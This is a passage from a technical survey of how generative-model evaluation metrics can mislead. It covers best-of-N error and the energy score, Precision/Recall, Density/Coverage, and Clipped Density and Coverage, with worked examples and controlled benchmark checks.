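Older work on quantisation confirms the general exponent. Quantisation theory studies how to represent a distribution by n points so that the average distance to the nearest point is as small as possible. By Zador's theorem, as Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026) state it in *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions*, the best points for distances raised to the power s have density proportional to p^(d/(d+s)). *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) credits the first rigorous proof to Graf and Luschgy, in 2000. The theorem concerns optimally placed points, while a generator draws its samples at random. Random placement makes the distances longer but doesn't change how they scale with Nq, so the exponent is the same. *The power of random information for numerical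 approximation and integration* (2022) refers to precise limit theorems for the random case by Cohort and Yukich.

Wasserstein distance behaves differently. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) considers n points of equal mass, placed to minimise the Wasserstein distance to a density. As n grows, the distribution of the points approaches that density, because each region's share of the points has to match its share of the mass.

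The flattening has a measurable effect if, for example, 90% of the real data is spread evenly over one region and 10% over another region of the same size. In one dimension, the coverage distance is lowest when the generator splits its samples 75/25 between the regions. A perfect generator splits them 90/10, which gives a coverage distance 25% above the minimum, the same as a 50/50 split.

In 20 dimensions the best split is 89/11, so flattening has almost disappeared, but the score also barely depends on the split. The 50/50 generator's coverage distance is only 1.8% above the perfect generator's, and producing 43% more samples would close that gap. Unequal sample counts alone can therefore reverse a ranking based on coverage distance.

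### Best-of-N error in forecasting

Forecasts often involve a few distinct outcomes and a small number of draws, so the large-N formula doesn't apply. Suppose each outcome is a point, all outcomes are equally far apart, and outcome k has true probability p_k and generated probability q_k. With m draws, the generator misses outcome k with probability (1 − q_k)^m. Since every miss costs the same, the expected error is proportional to

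Σ p_k (1 − q_k)^m.

Bennett proves that for m > 1 there is a single best generator, and that it makes

p_k (1 − q_k)^(m−1)

equal for all outcomes it produces. For two outcomes this means q₁/q₂ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/(m−1)). A junction where 90% of cars go straight and 10% turn gives the following.

| Draws m | Best split | Chance of a miss, perfect generator (90/10) | Chance of a miss, 50/50 generator |
|---|---|---|---|
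| 1 | 100/0 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 90/10 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 68/32 | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 58/42 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 54/46 | 1.9% | 0.002% |

The number of draws, N, can change which forecaster scores best. With one draw, the best strategy is never to predict a turn. With two, it is to predict the true probabilities. From four draws on, a forecaster that gives cars a 50% chance of turning beats one that has the probabilities exactly right, and at eight draws its error is about a tenth as large.

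With two draws (m = 2), the true distribution is optimal only because there are two outcomes. With five outcomes of probability 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%, the best generator for m = 2 gives two thirds of its samples to the first and one third to the second, and never produces the other three. At m = 8 the best shares are about 35%, 28%, 22%, 13% and 2%, so the middle outcomes are too common and the rarest is still too rare. Bennett shows that the shares approach 20% each as m grows. If the true probabilities are all equal, the true distribution is optimal for every m above 1, so a benchmark of that kind can't reveal these distortions.

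For many draws, the discrete rule tends to a 50/50 split and the density formula to 89/11 in 20 dimensions, because they describe different stages. While a generator may still miss a whole mode, the main penalty comes from missing one, and equal shares are the best protection against that. Once every mode holds plenty of samples, only distances within the modes matter, and the density formula applies. For tight modes in many dimensions, the preferred split can therefore move away from the truth and later most of the way back as the number of draws increases.

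Thiede and Brahma tested their result by finding which power k of a standard normal density gave the lowest best-of-256 error. In one dimension, the best k was 0.5, as both their theorem and the general formula predict. They then trained a small network on best-of-128 error to imitate mixtures of two normal distributions. The learned distribution was visibly too wide, and squaring its density reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between it and the true distribution from 0.128 to 0.019.

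They also tested the correction on recorded traffic from an American highway. After training with N = 100, they raised the predicted density of a car's position to various powers and chose the power that gave the observed positions the highest likelihood. The best powers at three time steps were 1.88, 2.12 and 2.12, close to the 2 that would undo a square root. The large-N formula would predict 1.5 in two dimensions, but cars on a highway vary mainly in their position along the lane, so the relevant dimension may be nearer one than two. This is weaker evidence than the test on normal distributions, because the fitted power would also correct excess spread from any other cause. For pedestrians, using a published model trained partly on best-of-N error, the best powers were 2.50 and 1.63 at the first two steps. At the third, the best power was below 1 and the correction no longer made sense.

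Forecasting papers had used best-of-N error to compare models trained to minimise it with models that were not. Thiede and Brahma object that a less sharp distribution scores better on this metric, and they recommend reporting the error together with the log-likelihood of the observed position at each time step.

### Too little spread in high dimensions

Everything so far makes the winning generator too wide. In high dimensions, with a realistic number of draws, it is too narrow.

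Song and Lee (2026), in *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?*, give a short argument. Let the real outcome x be normal with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, and let the generator draw Y from a normal distribution with the same mean, taken as zero, and standard deviation s. Then

‖Y − x‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 x·Y.

In many dimensions ‖x‖² is close to dσ² and ‖Y‖² is close to ds². The best of m draws is therefore mainly the one with the largest inner product x·Y, which is normal with standard deviation sσ√d. Write e_m for the expected maximum of m standard normal variables. The expected squared best-of-m error is then about

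dσ² + ds² − 2sσ√d · e_m,

and its minimum is at

s/σ = e_m / √d.

For m = 16, e_m is 1.77, so with d = 100 the best spread is about 0.18 of the true one. Raising m to 64 increases this only to 0.23. With σ = 1, the squared error is about 97 for the best generator, 100 for one that always returns the mean, and roughly 160 for the perfect generator. Most draws from a wide generator do not land near x, because almost all of them lie in directions unrelated to it. The average face scored better than real faces on Wasserstein distance for the same geometric reason.

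Increasing the number of draws helps very slowly. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky prove a limit theorem for targets that, like a high-dimensional Gaussian, concentrate near a sphere of radius r. They restrict the generator to points drawn uniformly from a sphere and look for the best radius for that sphere. If the number of draws grows as λᵈ in d dimensions, the best radius tends to r√(1 − 1/λ²). If it grows more slowly than exponentially, the best radius tends to zero. For the squared radius to reach half its true value, λ must be √2, which means about 10¹⁵ draws in 100 dimensions.

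Whether the best generator flattens or shrinks the target distribution depends on the number of samples, n. For a Gaussian target, the best points have √(1 + s/d) times the true spread when n is unlimited, where s is now the power of the distance, and a much smaller spread when n is limited. The large-n answer can be far from the best one at intermediate n. With d = 10, n = 1,000 and fifth powers of distances, Pronzato and Zhigljavsky found that the best generator's expected error was only 78% of the error from the Gaussian that is optimal for unlimited n. For data spread evenly in an eight-dimensional ball, with squared distances and 1,000 draws, the best generator puts every sample on one of two concentric spheres. It beats the true distribution by 7%, and a version with four spheres still beats it by almost 4% at 100,000 draws.

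This also casts doubt on a result in Thiede and Brahma. They repeated their test of powers with a ten-dimensional normal distribution and reported a best power near 0.5 even for small N, which would mean a variance twice the true one. The density formula gives a best power of 0.91 for unlimited draws. For m = 256 draws in d = 10 dimensions, a formula from information theory that Song and Lee cite gives a best variance of 1 − m^(−2/d), or two thirds of the true one, which corresponds to a power of about 1.5. Neither value is compatible with 0.5. Thiede and Brahma do not explain their result, and it should not count as support for the square root in high dimensions.

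### What happens to models trained on best-of-m error

Training a model to minimise a metric shows what that metric rewards. *Explorative Modeling* (2026) proposes best-of-K training as a general method, which draws K candidates, finds the one closest to the real example, and updates the model through that one alone. Song and Lee applied the same idea to world models, which predict what a camera will see next. Their models predict DINO features of the next frame in one step. For comparison, they trained a model with flow matching, a relative of diffusion, which took 50 steps.

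To test the flattening, they animated a ball that leaves a wall in one of two directions. The more common direction occurred 78.7% of the time in the test situations. Models trained with m = 2, 4 and 16 produced it in 82%, 65% and 57% of their samples, while Bennett's rule predicts 79%, 61% and 52%. Flow matching, which should reproduce the true frequency, produced it in 83%, so the method of reading directions off the predicted features seems to add about four points for every model. Relative to flow matching, the trained networks' drops at m = 4 and 16 were 18 and 26 points, close to the 18 and 27 predicted by the rule, which was derived for an ideal network.

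Shrinkage appeared on BAIR, a collection of real videos of a robot arm pushing objects. The ratio of the samples' spread to the model's error was 0.22 at m = 4, 0.45 at m = 16 and 0.54 at m = 64. The formula e_m/√d reproduces this growth fairly well when d is about 27, the value fitted at m = 16. But an attempt to measure d independently gave about 1,030, which would make the spread five times smaller than observed. In a later analysis, the samples for any one situation varied along only one to three directions. The shrinkage is well established, but the model of equal shrinkage in all directions describes it only loosely.

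On the same videos, the ranking of the two models depended on the metric. Sixteen frames ahead, the best-of-m model had a much lower best-of-16 error than flow matching (0.527 against 0.843). But it did worse on the Fréchet distance (2.09 against 1.38) and on nearest-neighbour Recall (0.15 against 0.84). A paper that reported only best-of-16 error would have ranked the best-of-m model higher, even though it leaves out most of the variety in the data.

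A model with narrow spread can still find distinct outcomes. In another animation, with four equally likely directions, 16 samples from the model trained with m = 16 hit 93% of the possible outcomes, compared with 79% for flow matching; an ideal generator would hit 99%. When the uncertainty consists of a few alternatives, best-of-m training finds them but does not learn their probabilities.

### The energy score

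A different remedy is to keep the distances and add a term for spread. The energy score of a generator Q for an observed outcome y is

ES(Q, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent samples from Q. Lower is better. The first term rewards samples near the outcome, and the second subtracts half the typical distance between samples, so repeating a single output forfeits the credit for spread. A version with distances raised to a power β between 0 and 2 works in the same way.

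The energy score is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value has a unique minimum at the true distribution. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), which trains a one-step generator with a score of this kind, notes that log-likelihood is also strictly proper. The energy score needs only samples. *Reverse Markov Learning* (2025) describes it as a special case of the kernel score, and the distance it defines between distributions, the energy distance, is a kernel discrepancy.

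When the data have two point-like modes a distance D apart, a generator that gives the first mode a share q instead of the true share p has an expected score D(q − p)² above the minimum. Drawing more samples therefore does not reduce the penalty for wrong proportions.

Because the score is strictly proper, the perfect generator is guaranteed to rank first, but this does little to determine the order of imperfect ones. On a line, the score's excess over its minimum equals the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative curves. For the three generators with modes at 0 and 10, this comes to 0.10 for A, 0.41 for C and 1.69 for B. The order A, C, B differs from the order under Wasserstein, fidelity and coverage distance. It puts first the generator that never produces the rare type, because squaring the gap makes a missing 10% count for little.

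*ESP* (Makabe, Kim and Matsushita, 2026) argues for training robots with the energy score. It argues that best-of-K error with a fixed K is not strictly proper in general, so a distribution other than the true one may minimise it. In the paper's test, the correct answer lies on one of two equally likely branches, and a prediction counts as a match if it is within three standard deviations of either. The match rate was 96.2% for energy-score training, 91.9% for best-of-8 training and 97.1% for flow matching with ten steps. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rates were 91.8%, 86.6% and 89.1%, in the same order.

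These results favour the energy score, but they don't test its main theoretical advantage. A generator that used only one branch could match 100% of the time. Equal branches are also the case in which best-of-K training has the right optimum.

Song and Lee object that the guarantee assumes unlimited data. In many training sets, each situation occurs once, with one recorded outcome. On such data, a model gets the lowest energy score by memorising the recorded outcome for every training situation, and drawing more samples does not weaken this incentive. With best-of-m error, the incentive fades as m grows, because a model that spreads its samples over all the outcomes will hit the recorded one given enough draws. In the four-direction animation, the advantage of memorising was 21% of the m = 1 error at m = 4 and 0.5% at m = 16. For the energy score, it stays at 50% of the score's first term.

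The trained models behaved accordingly. A model that hasn't memorised its training data should put 25% of its samples on the outcome recorded for a training situation, because the four directions are equally likely and the appearance is new in every episode. The energy-score models put 87% there with 8 candidates and 97% with 16. The best-of-m models put 75% there at m = 4 and 29% at m = 16. In new situations, the energy-score models found only 36% and 28% of the possible outcomes. They weren't better calibrated with unequal probabilities either, and gave the common direction 89% instead of 79%.

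Song and Lee also rebuilt the two-branch test. When every training situation was new, energy-score training did slightly better than best-of-m training, 94% to 92%, much as Makabe and colleagues had found. With 1,024 fixed situations, each with an irrelevant 16-number label that identified it, the energy-score model memorised almost everything and rarely found both branches in a new situation. Removing the label or using at least 16,384 situations fixed this. The models were small, and the explanation came after the first observations, but Song and Lee wrote down their follow-up predictions in advance, and these held.

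Memorisation is an argument against training on the energy score but not against evaluating with it, because a model that has memorised its training data makes confident wrong predictions on held-out outcomes and so scores badly. Song and Lee's other objection does apply to evaluation. In high dimensions, the energy score depends mostly on the size of the samples' spread and hardly on its direction. In an animation where situations repeated, leaving nothing to memorise, the energy-score model still had a larger error than the best-of-m model (8.9 pixels against 7.2). The energy-score model's samples differed from one another mainly in ways that did not correspond to different object positions.

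## What coverage and precision scores count

Wasserstein and nearest-neighbour scores add up distances. Coverage and precision scores instead count the items that lie within some radius, so a single distant outlier can't dominate the total. But every item within the radius counts equally, however close it is, so a generator can get a perfect score without matching the data.

### Counting known modes

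Mode coverage requires a list of modes, a radius, and a minimum number or share of samples for a mode to count as covered.

If one sample is enough to count a mode as covered, the score depends on how many samples the evaluator draws. When a fraction q of a generator's output falls in a mode, the probability that N draws include at least one sample from that mode is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.1%, this is 63% with 1,000 samples and more than 99.99% with 10,000. These probabilities are the same even if the mode makes up 10% of the real data.

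A minimum share removes most of this dependence but introduces a sharp cutoff. With a minimum of 1%, a generator that gives the mode 0.9% of its samples gets the same result as one that never produces it, while one that gives it 1.1% gets the same result as one that gives it the correct 10%. A fixed fraction of each mode's real share is a safer minimum than a flat 1%, because in a data set with 1,000 equally common classes, no generator could reach 1% on more than 100 of them.

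A generator can get the maximum mode coverage score by repeating one image per mode just often enough to reach the minimum count, however bad the rest of its output is.

### Precision and Recall

Precision and recall do not need a list of modes. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) introduced them because FID could not distinguish poor samples from missing modes. In the paper's example, one GAN generated realistic images of only some of the ten digits and another generated poor images of all ten, yet the two had almost the same FID (32 and 29).

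Their definition splits the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q into a shared part μ and leftovers:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P,  Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

If such a split exists, the generator has precision α at recall β. Different choices of the shared part μ give different pairs, which form a curve. Suppose P puts 90% of its probability on one mode and 10% on another, and Q puts 50% on each. Taking Q as the shared part gives precision 1 at recall 0.2, and taking P gives precision 0.56 at recall 1. Between these points, the curve passes through precision 0.6 at recall 0.6, where both values equal 1 minus the total variation distance between P and Q. Only a perfect generator reaches 1 on both at once. But reporting only the highest precision and the highest recall gives 1 and 1 for this generator too, because it produces both modes and nothing else.

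To compute the curve, Sajjadi and colleagues encoded both sets of images, grouped them into 20 clusters and compared how many real and generated images fell into each. How the images are distributed within a cluster doesn't affect the result. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found a worse problem. They restricted a face generator's random input so that it produced clean but very similar faces, and the cluster method gave these the lowest precision of the four settings they compared. They attribute this to so many similar faces forming clusters that contain no real images.

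They went back to the two ends of the curve and estimated them with neighbourhood balls. Let r_k(x) be the distance from a real item x to its k-th nearest neighbour among the real items. A generated sample y counts as realistic if

‖y − x‖ ≤ r_k(x) for at least one real item x.

Precision is the share of generated samples that pass, and Recall is the share of real samples that pass the same test with the two sets swapped. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 samples per set and k = 3, which kept the scores away from 0 and 1 in most of their tests. They meant the pair to supplement scores such as FID.

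A generator that repeats a single real image gets a Precision of 1. Its Recall should be low, but adding two outliers can bring it close to 1. Suppose a generator produces 9,998 copies of one real image and two junk images that lie extremely far away in opposite directions. The three nearest neighbours of each junk image are all copies, so its ball reaches back to the copied image. The ball is so large that its edge is almost flat near the real data, and it contains nearly all the real data on its side. Together the two balls contain nearly all the real data. The generator therefore has a Precision of 0.9998 and a Recall close to 1, with only three distinct outputs.

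Encoders rarely place images that far apart, but a milder form of this inflation occurs in practice. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) sorted the output of a face generator and a bedroom generator into ordinary images and outliers, at a ratio of ten to one. The outliers were visibly more distorted, yet adding them raised Recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms.

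A perfect generator scores below 1 on Precision and Recall. When Naeem and colleagues drew the real and generated samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, Precision was 0.68 and Recall 0.67. These values change with the data, and no simple formula predicts them because the balls overlap in complicated ways. A Precision of 0.7 could therefore be excellent on one data set and poor on another.

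### Density and Coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real items. For N real items and M generated samples,

Density = (1 / kM) · (number of pairs in which a generated sample lies in a real ball),

Coverage = (1 / N) · (number of real balls that contain at least one generated sample).

Density gives a generated sample more credit when more balls contain it, so a sample that lies only in the oversized ball of one real outlier scores just 1/k. Coverage draws balls around the real samples instead of the generated ones, so poor generated samples cannot enlarge the balls.

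Both have a known expected value for a perfect generator. For Density it is 1. For Coverage, take one real item and pool the other N − 1 real items with the M generated ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, every order of distance from the chosen item is equally likely. Its ball is empty only if the k nearest items in the pool are all real, so

E[Coverage] = 1 − [(N − 1) ⋯ (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) ⋯ (M + N − k)].

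For large sets of equal size, the expected coverage of a perfect generator tends to 1 − 1/2^k, whatever the distribution or dimension. Naeem and colleagues wanted a perfect generator to score above 0.95, so they used this formula to choose k = 5, which gives 0.969 with 10,000 items in each set.

The same argument shows how Coverage treats wrong proportions. If generated samples are w times as common as real items around some point, a small ball there contains no generated samples with probability about (1 + w)^(−k). For the data with a 90/10 split, a generator that splits its samples 50/50 but is otherwise perfect gets 0.90 at k = 5, and one that drops the rare mode gets 0.88. Among generators that draw independent samples from a density, the true distribution has the highest expected Coverage when the real and generated sets are both large, which is not true of coverage distance.

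This advantage shrinks when the generated set is larger than the reference set. With 50,000 samples against 10,000 real items, the 50/50 generator scores 1.00 to two decimals, because even the under-sampled mode has enough samples to put at least one in nearly every ball.

Deliberately placed samples can score higher than samples from the true distribution. Suppose the 10,000 real items form tight groups of six, far from one another. At k = 5, each ball spans its group, so one copied item per group falls inside all six balls. About 1,667 of 10,000 generated samples are then enough for a Coverage of 1.00, compared with 0.969 for a perfect generator. The other 8,333 can all be copies of the same item, and Precision is still 1.00 and Density 1.2.

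### Two pentagons

In a small example by Vashist and colleagues, a generated set gets perfect scores without any repetition or outliers. The five real points are the corners of a regular pentagon at distance 1 from the centre. The generated set has six points, none of which coincides with a real one. One is at the centre, and the other five are the corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and √5/2 ≈ 1.118 times as large.

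At k = 1, each real ball has a radius equal to the side of the real pentagon, about 1.176. The central point is 1 away from every real point, so it lies in all five balls, which alone makes Coverage 1.00. Each outer generated point is about 0.664 from its two nearest real points and lies in both their balls, so Precision is also 1.00. Density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.5. The ball around the central generated point has a radius of 1.118, the distance to the outer generated points, so it contains every real point and Recall is 1.00.

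The Fréchet distance is zero too, because the two sets have the same mean and sample covariance. But the fidelity distance is about 0.72 and the coverage distance is about 0.66.

The example has only five real points and does not show that the scores often fail this way. The real points are 1.18 apart, so most of the generated points are closer to a real point than the real points are to each other. The ball scores are right to accept the generated points if the true data fill the whole disc, but all six are wrong if the true data form five tight clusters. Ball scores treat the gaps between neighbouring real points as filled, and those gaps are wide when data are sparse.

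### How much of the score comes from k

A larger k enlarges every ball, so more items count as hits. Vashist and colleagues measured this effect for iMF-XL/2, a one-step image generator, using Inception-v3 features of 10,000 generated images and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the expected Coverage of a perfect generator.

| k | Precision | Recall | Coverage | 1 − 1/2^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
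| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Increasing k from 1 to 3 raises Precision from 0.52 to 0.78 and Coverage from 0.50 to 0.88 for the same images, so Precision scores reported at different values of k do not measure the same thing.

The Coverage column also matches the last column at every k. At k = 1, the generator's Coverage is 0.50, which is also the expected score for a second set of real photographs. With these features, Coverage can therefore hardly rank a better generator above this one. Precision has a similar problem. In the oracle test, real photographs had a Precision of 0.51 at k = 1, slightly below the generator's 0.52.

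Changing k can also change a ranking. With normalised DINOv2 features and 100,000 samples, Vashist and colleagues found a Precision of 0.12 for BigGAN, an older GAN, and 0.11 for Drifting-B, a recent one-step model. At k = 3 the order was reversed, with BigGAN at 0.29 and Drifting-B at 0.30. These differences are tiny, but the scores also varied very little between repeated runs.

### Inside and outside in high dimensions

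In high dimensions, Precision and Recall respond very differently to samples slightly too close to the centre of the data than to samples slightly too far out. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) shows this with spheres.

Let the real data lie on a sphere of radius 1. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so two real items are about √2 apart, and the ball around each real item has a radius close to √2. A generated sample at distance s from the centre is about √(1 + s²) from each real item, which is less than √2 if s is below 1 and more if s is above 1. As the dimension grows, precision therefore tends to 1 for any generator whose samples lie inside the sphere and to 0 for any whose samples lie outside it, however small the gap.

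Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove both limits for sample sizes that grow more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. With unlimited data the balls would shrink and the effect would disappear. The proofs cover only spheres, though the researchers report consistent behaviour on photographs from CelebA and CIFAR-10.

Recall uses balls around the generated samples, which gives it the opposite bias to Precision. Coverage uses balls around the real samples, so it has the same bias as Precision. A generator whose samples are slightly too close to the centre gets a Coverage near 1 and a Recall near 0, and one whose samples are slightly too far out gets the reverse. Coverage and Recall are both meant to measure diversity, but they rank these two generators in opposite orders.

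The extreme case is a generator that only produces the average item. With 10,000 real items spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 200 dimensions, the average item is at the centre, 1 away from every real item. A real item's fifth-nearest neighbour is typically about 1.2 away, so the centre lies in practically every ball. Precision and Coverage are both about 1.00 and Density is about 2,000, even though the generator's only output resembles none of the data.

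As a remedy, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed pair each score with a version that draws the balls around the other set and take the lower of the two. Symmetric Recall is the minimum of Recall and Coverage. Symmetric Precision is the minimum of Precision and the share of generated samples whose own balls contain a real item. The average-item generator fails both, because its copies have balls of radius zero.

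Taking the minimum does not help with the pentagons, where both symmetric scores are 1.00. It also makes symmetric Precision depend on the sample size. When Vashist and colleagues compared real photographs with a fixed reference set of 10,000, symmetric Precision at k = 1 was 0.50 for 10,000 photographs, 0.25 for 30,000 and 0.17 for 50,000. Naeem and colleagues' formula predicts these values when the two sets are swapped. As photographs are added, the balls around them shrink and a smaller fraction of the balls contain a reference image, although the photographs are just as real.

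### Typical and untypical samples

Precision and Recall count common and very rare types of item equally. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a generator of cat pictures that mostly produces caracals, which are rare in the real data. The generator can have perfect Precision and Recall as long as it also produces the other cats.

α-precision, written P_α, is the share of generated samples that fall in the smallest region holding a share α of the real data, which is where the data are densest. A perfect generator has P_α = α for every α. β-recall is the share of real items that fall in the smallest region holding a share β of the generated distribution, and its ideal value is β. Ordinary Precision and Recall use the whole region each distribution occupies, so they are the cases α = 1 and β = 1.

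To summarise the curve in one number, Alaa and colleagues use

1 − 2 ∫ |P_α − α| dα,

where α runs from 0 to 1. Consider again data spread evenly over two regions of equal size, with 90% in one and 10% in the other. For a generator that splits its samples 50/50, P_α is 0.5 instead of 0.9 at α = 0.9, and the summary score is 0.60. Ordinary Precision would be 1.

Only the true distribution scores perfectly on both curves. Let f be the real density and g the generated one. The smallest region holding a given share of the real data is the set where f exceeds some level. If P_α = α for every α, then f − g integrates to zero over every such set, and integrating over all levels gives ∫ f(f − g) = 0. Perfect β-recall gives ∫ g(f − g) = 0 in the same way. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ∫ (f − g)² = 0, so f and g are equal.

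The guarantee assumes one can find the densest regions. Alaa and colleagues train an encoder that arranges the data around a centre, so that spheres around that centre can serve as those regions. Some users skip the encoder. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), a paper on synthetic tables, uses the "naive" α-precision from the software package SynthCity, which rescales the data and draws spheres around the centre of the real items.

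Naive α-precision only checks whether the generated samples have the right distances from the centre. If 90% of the real data is at 0 and 10% is at 10, the mean is 1 and the distances are 1 and 9. A generator that puts 90% of its samples at 2 and 10% at −8 has the same distances, so it gets a perfect score even though none of its samples match a real value.

### What clipping repairs

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) keeps the nearest-neighbour balls but limits how much any one item can contribute. It first addresses Density, where good samples can score high enough to hide bad ones. In its example, there are three real points and k = 2. Two generated samples in the middle lie in all three balls and score 3/2 each, while a third lies far away and scores 0. The average is 1, the same as for a perfect generator.

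Outliers among the real images can inflate a model's Density score. RESFLOW, a 2019 model trained on CIFAR-10, has a Density of 2.47, while PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models, has 0.65. Salvy and colleagues found that 48,373 of the 50,000 balls around real images contained no RESFLOW images, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on unusual photographs, including an almost entirely grey picture of a ship and one of a cat on an object of the same colour.

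Clipped Density modifies Density by capping each ball's radius at the median radius and each generated sample's score at 1. It then divides the result by the score that the real data get when each real item is tested against the balls of the others, and caps the quotient at 1. RESFLOW falls to 0.00 and PFGM++ gets 0.39, which reverses their order. Limiting the radii was enough to bring RESFLOW's score to zero.

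In Clipped Coverage, a real item scores j/k if its ball holds j generated samples, up to a maximum of 1, so full credit requires at least k samples. In the example with groups of six, one copied item per group gives a score of about 0.20 instead of 1.00. The balls keep their full radii, so each still contains the same number of real items.

Even with a perfect generator, some balls contain fewer than k samples by chance, so the raw average at k = 5 is only about 0.75. Salvy and colleagues derive the raw score expected when a given share of a perfect generator's samples is replaced by noise, and use it to convert raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, a set with 40% real images and 60% noise scores 0.4.

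This makes the number easier to interpret than a Precision of 0.4. For example, a GAN for chest X-rays scored 0.06 on Clipped Density and 0.03 on Clipped Coverage, which is low enough to signal a problem without comparing it to another model. But the scores don't identify the actual fault. A Clipped Coverage of 0.4 means the generator scores the same as a mixture of 40% good images and 60% noise, and a generator that produces flawless images of too few types can also get that score.

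Neither change removes the bias towards the centre in high dimensions. On the 200-dimensional sphere, the median radius is still about 1.2, so each clipped ball still contains the centre, where every copy of the average item lies. A generator that repeats the average item therefore scores about 1.00 on both Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage. The effect should be weaker for real image features, which vary in fewer directions and are less evenly spread. An exact copy of the reference set also gets a perfect score on both, and Salvy and colleagues recommend separate tests for memorisation.

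## Controlled tests on artificial distributions and altered images

The pentagons and the repeated average item prove that a score can fail, but they are extreme cases. Controlled tests are a fairer way to judge the scores. A researcher makes a real set and a generated set that differ in one known way, such as a missing mode, then increases the difference step by step and checks whether each score changes with it.

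### Twelve scores and fourteen checks

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six fidelity scores and six diversity scores. Eight are familiar: Precision and Recall, Density and Coverage, symmetric Precision and Recall, and the one-number summaries of α-precision and β-recall. Of the other four, precision cover and recall cover require several items of the other set inside a ball instead of one. Probabilistic precision and recall use the same radius for every ball and give partial credit that decreases with distance from the centre.

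The researchers collected failures reported in earlier papers, added a few of their own, and turned them into 14 checks. In the simplest one, the real and generated data are both standard Gaussians, and the generated mean moves from far on one side of the real mean to far on the other. A program applies two tests to the curve of each score, averaged over ten repeats with 1,000 points in each set. The purpose test requires the score to peak where the means coincide, at least 0.2 above both ends. The bounds test requires it to be within 0.05 of 1 at the peak and within 0.05 of 0 at the ends. To pass a test, a score must meet these requirements in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

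All twelve scores passed the purpose test on that check. Their totals over the whole suite are much lower.

| Score | Purpose tests passed (of 14) | Bounds tests passed (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 | 2 |
| Density | 8 | 8 |
| α-precision | 6 | 3 |
| Precision cover | 4 | 5 |
| Symmetric Precision | 5 | 4 |
| Probabilistic precision | 9 | 2 |
| Recall | 5 | 4 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 |
| β-recall | 5 | 3 |
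| Recall cover | 4 | 8 |
| Symmetric Recall | 5 | 3 |
| Probabilistic recall | 7 | 2 |

Probabilistic precision passes the most purpose checks and ties for the fewest passes on the bounds checks. It usually moves in the right direction, but its value is a poor guide to how good a generator is. Other scores have the same problem. In 64 dimensions, α-precision reached only about 0.5 at best, while in fewer dimensions 0.5 meant poor data. Density climbed to about 200 in some high-dimensional checks, although identical distributions scored about 1. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve scores can be used to judge whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

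The table also shows that fixing one problem with a score can make it worse at other tests. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed designed the two symmetric scores for data on the surface of a sphere, and only these two passed both tests on that check. But symmetric Precision passed fewer purpose tests than the ordinary Precision it was meant to improve, and it failed basic checks such as detecting a generated Gaussian with the wrong standard deviation.

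### The checks that every score failed

One check hides a large difference among many irrelevant coordinates. The real data are standard normal in every coordinate, and the generated data are too, except that the mean of the first coordinate is 6. Splitting that coordinate at 3 separates the two sets with 99.9% accuracy. The scores should have stayed near zero as the number of other coordinates grew from 1 to 1,000, but none of the twelve scores passed the purpose test.

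This happens because the shift barely changes the distances between points. With 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, the squared distance between two real points is about 2,002, so they are about 44.7 apart. The shift adds 36 to the squared distance between a real and a generated point, which raises the distance to about 45.1. Individual distances vary by about 1 anyway, so the increase is lost in the random variation. Räisä and colleagues suggest that α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing because they use a trained encoder, which learned to emphasise the relevant coordinate. The Fréchet distance was not in the suite, but with unlimited samples it would be 36 for any number of irrelevant coordinates, because it compares the means directly.

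Another check compares continuous values with values rounded to whole numbers. This matters for tables, where a generator may produce a household with 2.37 children. Both sets come from a Gaussian whose standard deviation grows from 1 to 1,000. All twelve scores failed this check too, mostly when the rounding was very small relative to the spread of the data. At a standard deviation of 1,000, rounding moves a value by 0.25 on average, while neighbouring values in a set of 1,000 are at least 2.5 apart on average. No score that depends on distances could be expected to detect such small changes, but an evaluator who cares about whole numbers can check for them directly.

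The two remaining failures that all the scores share are harder to interpret. The real and generated data fill two cubes of side 1 that overlap in 20% of their volume, and a score passes if it is close to 0.2. To keep the overlap at 20%, the cubes have to move closer together as the dimension rises. The distance between their centres is 0.80 in one dimension, 0.52 in eight and 0.20 in 64, while two random points in the 64-dimensional cube are about 3.3 apart. The Wasserstein distance between the cubes therefore falls by three quarters while the overlap stays the same. A score that fails to return 0.2 is at fault only if the user wants to measure overlap.

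### Merged modes and fading modes

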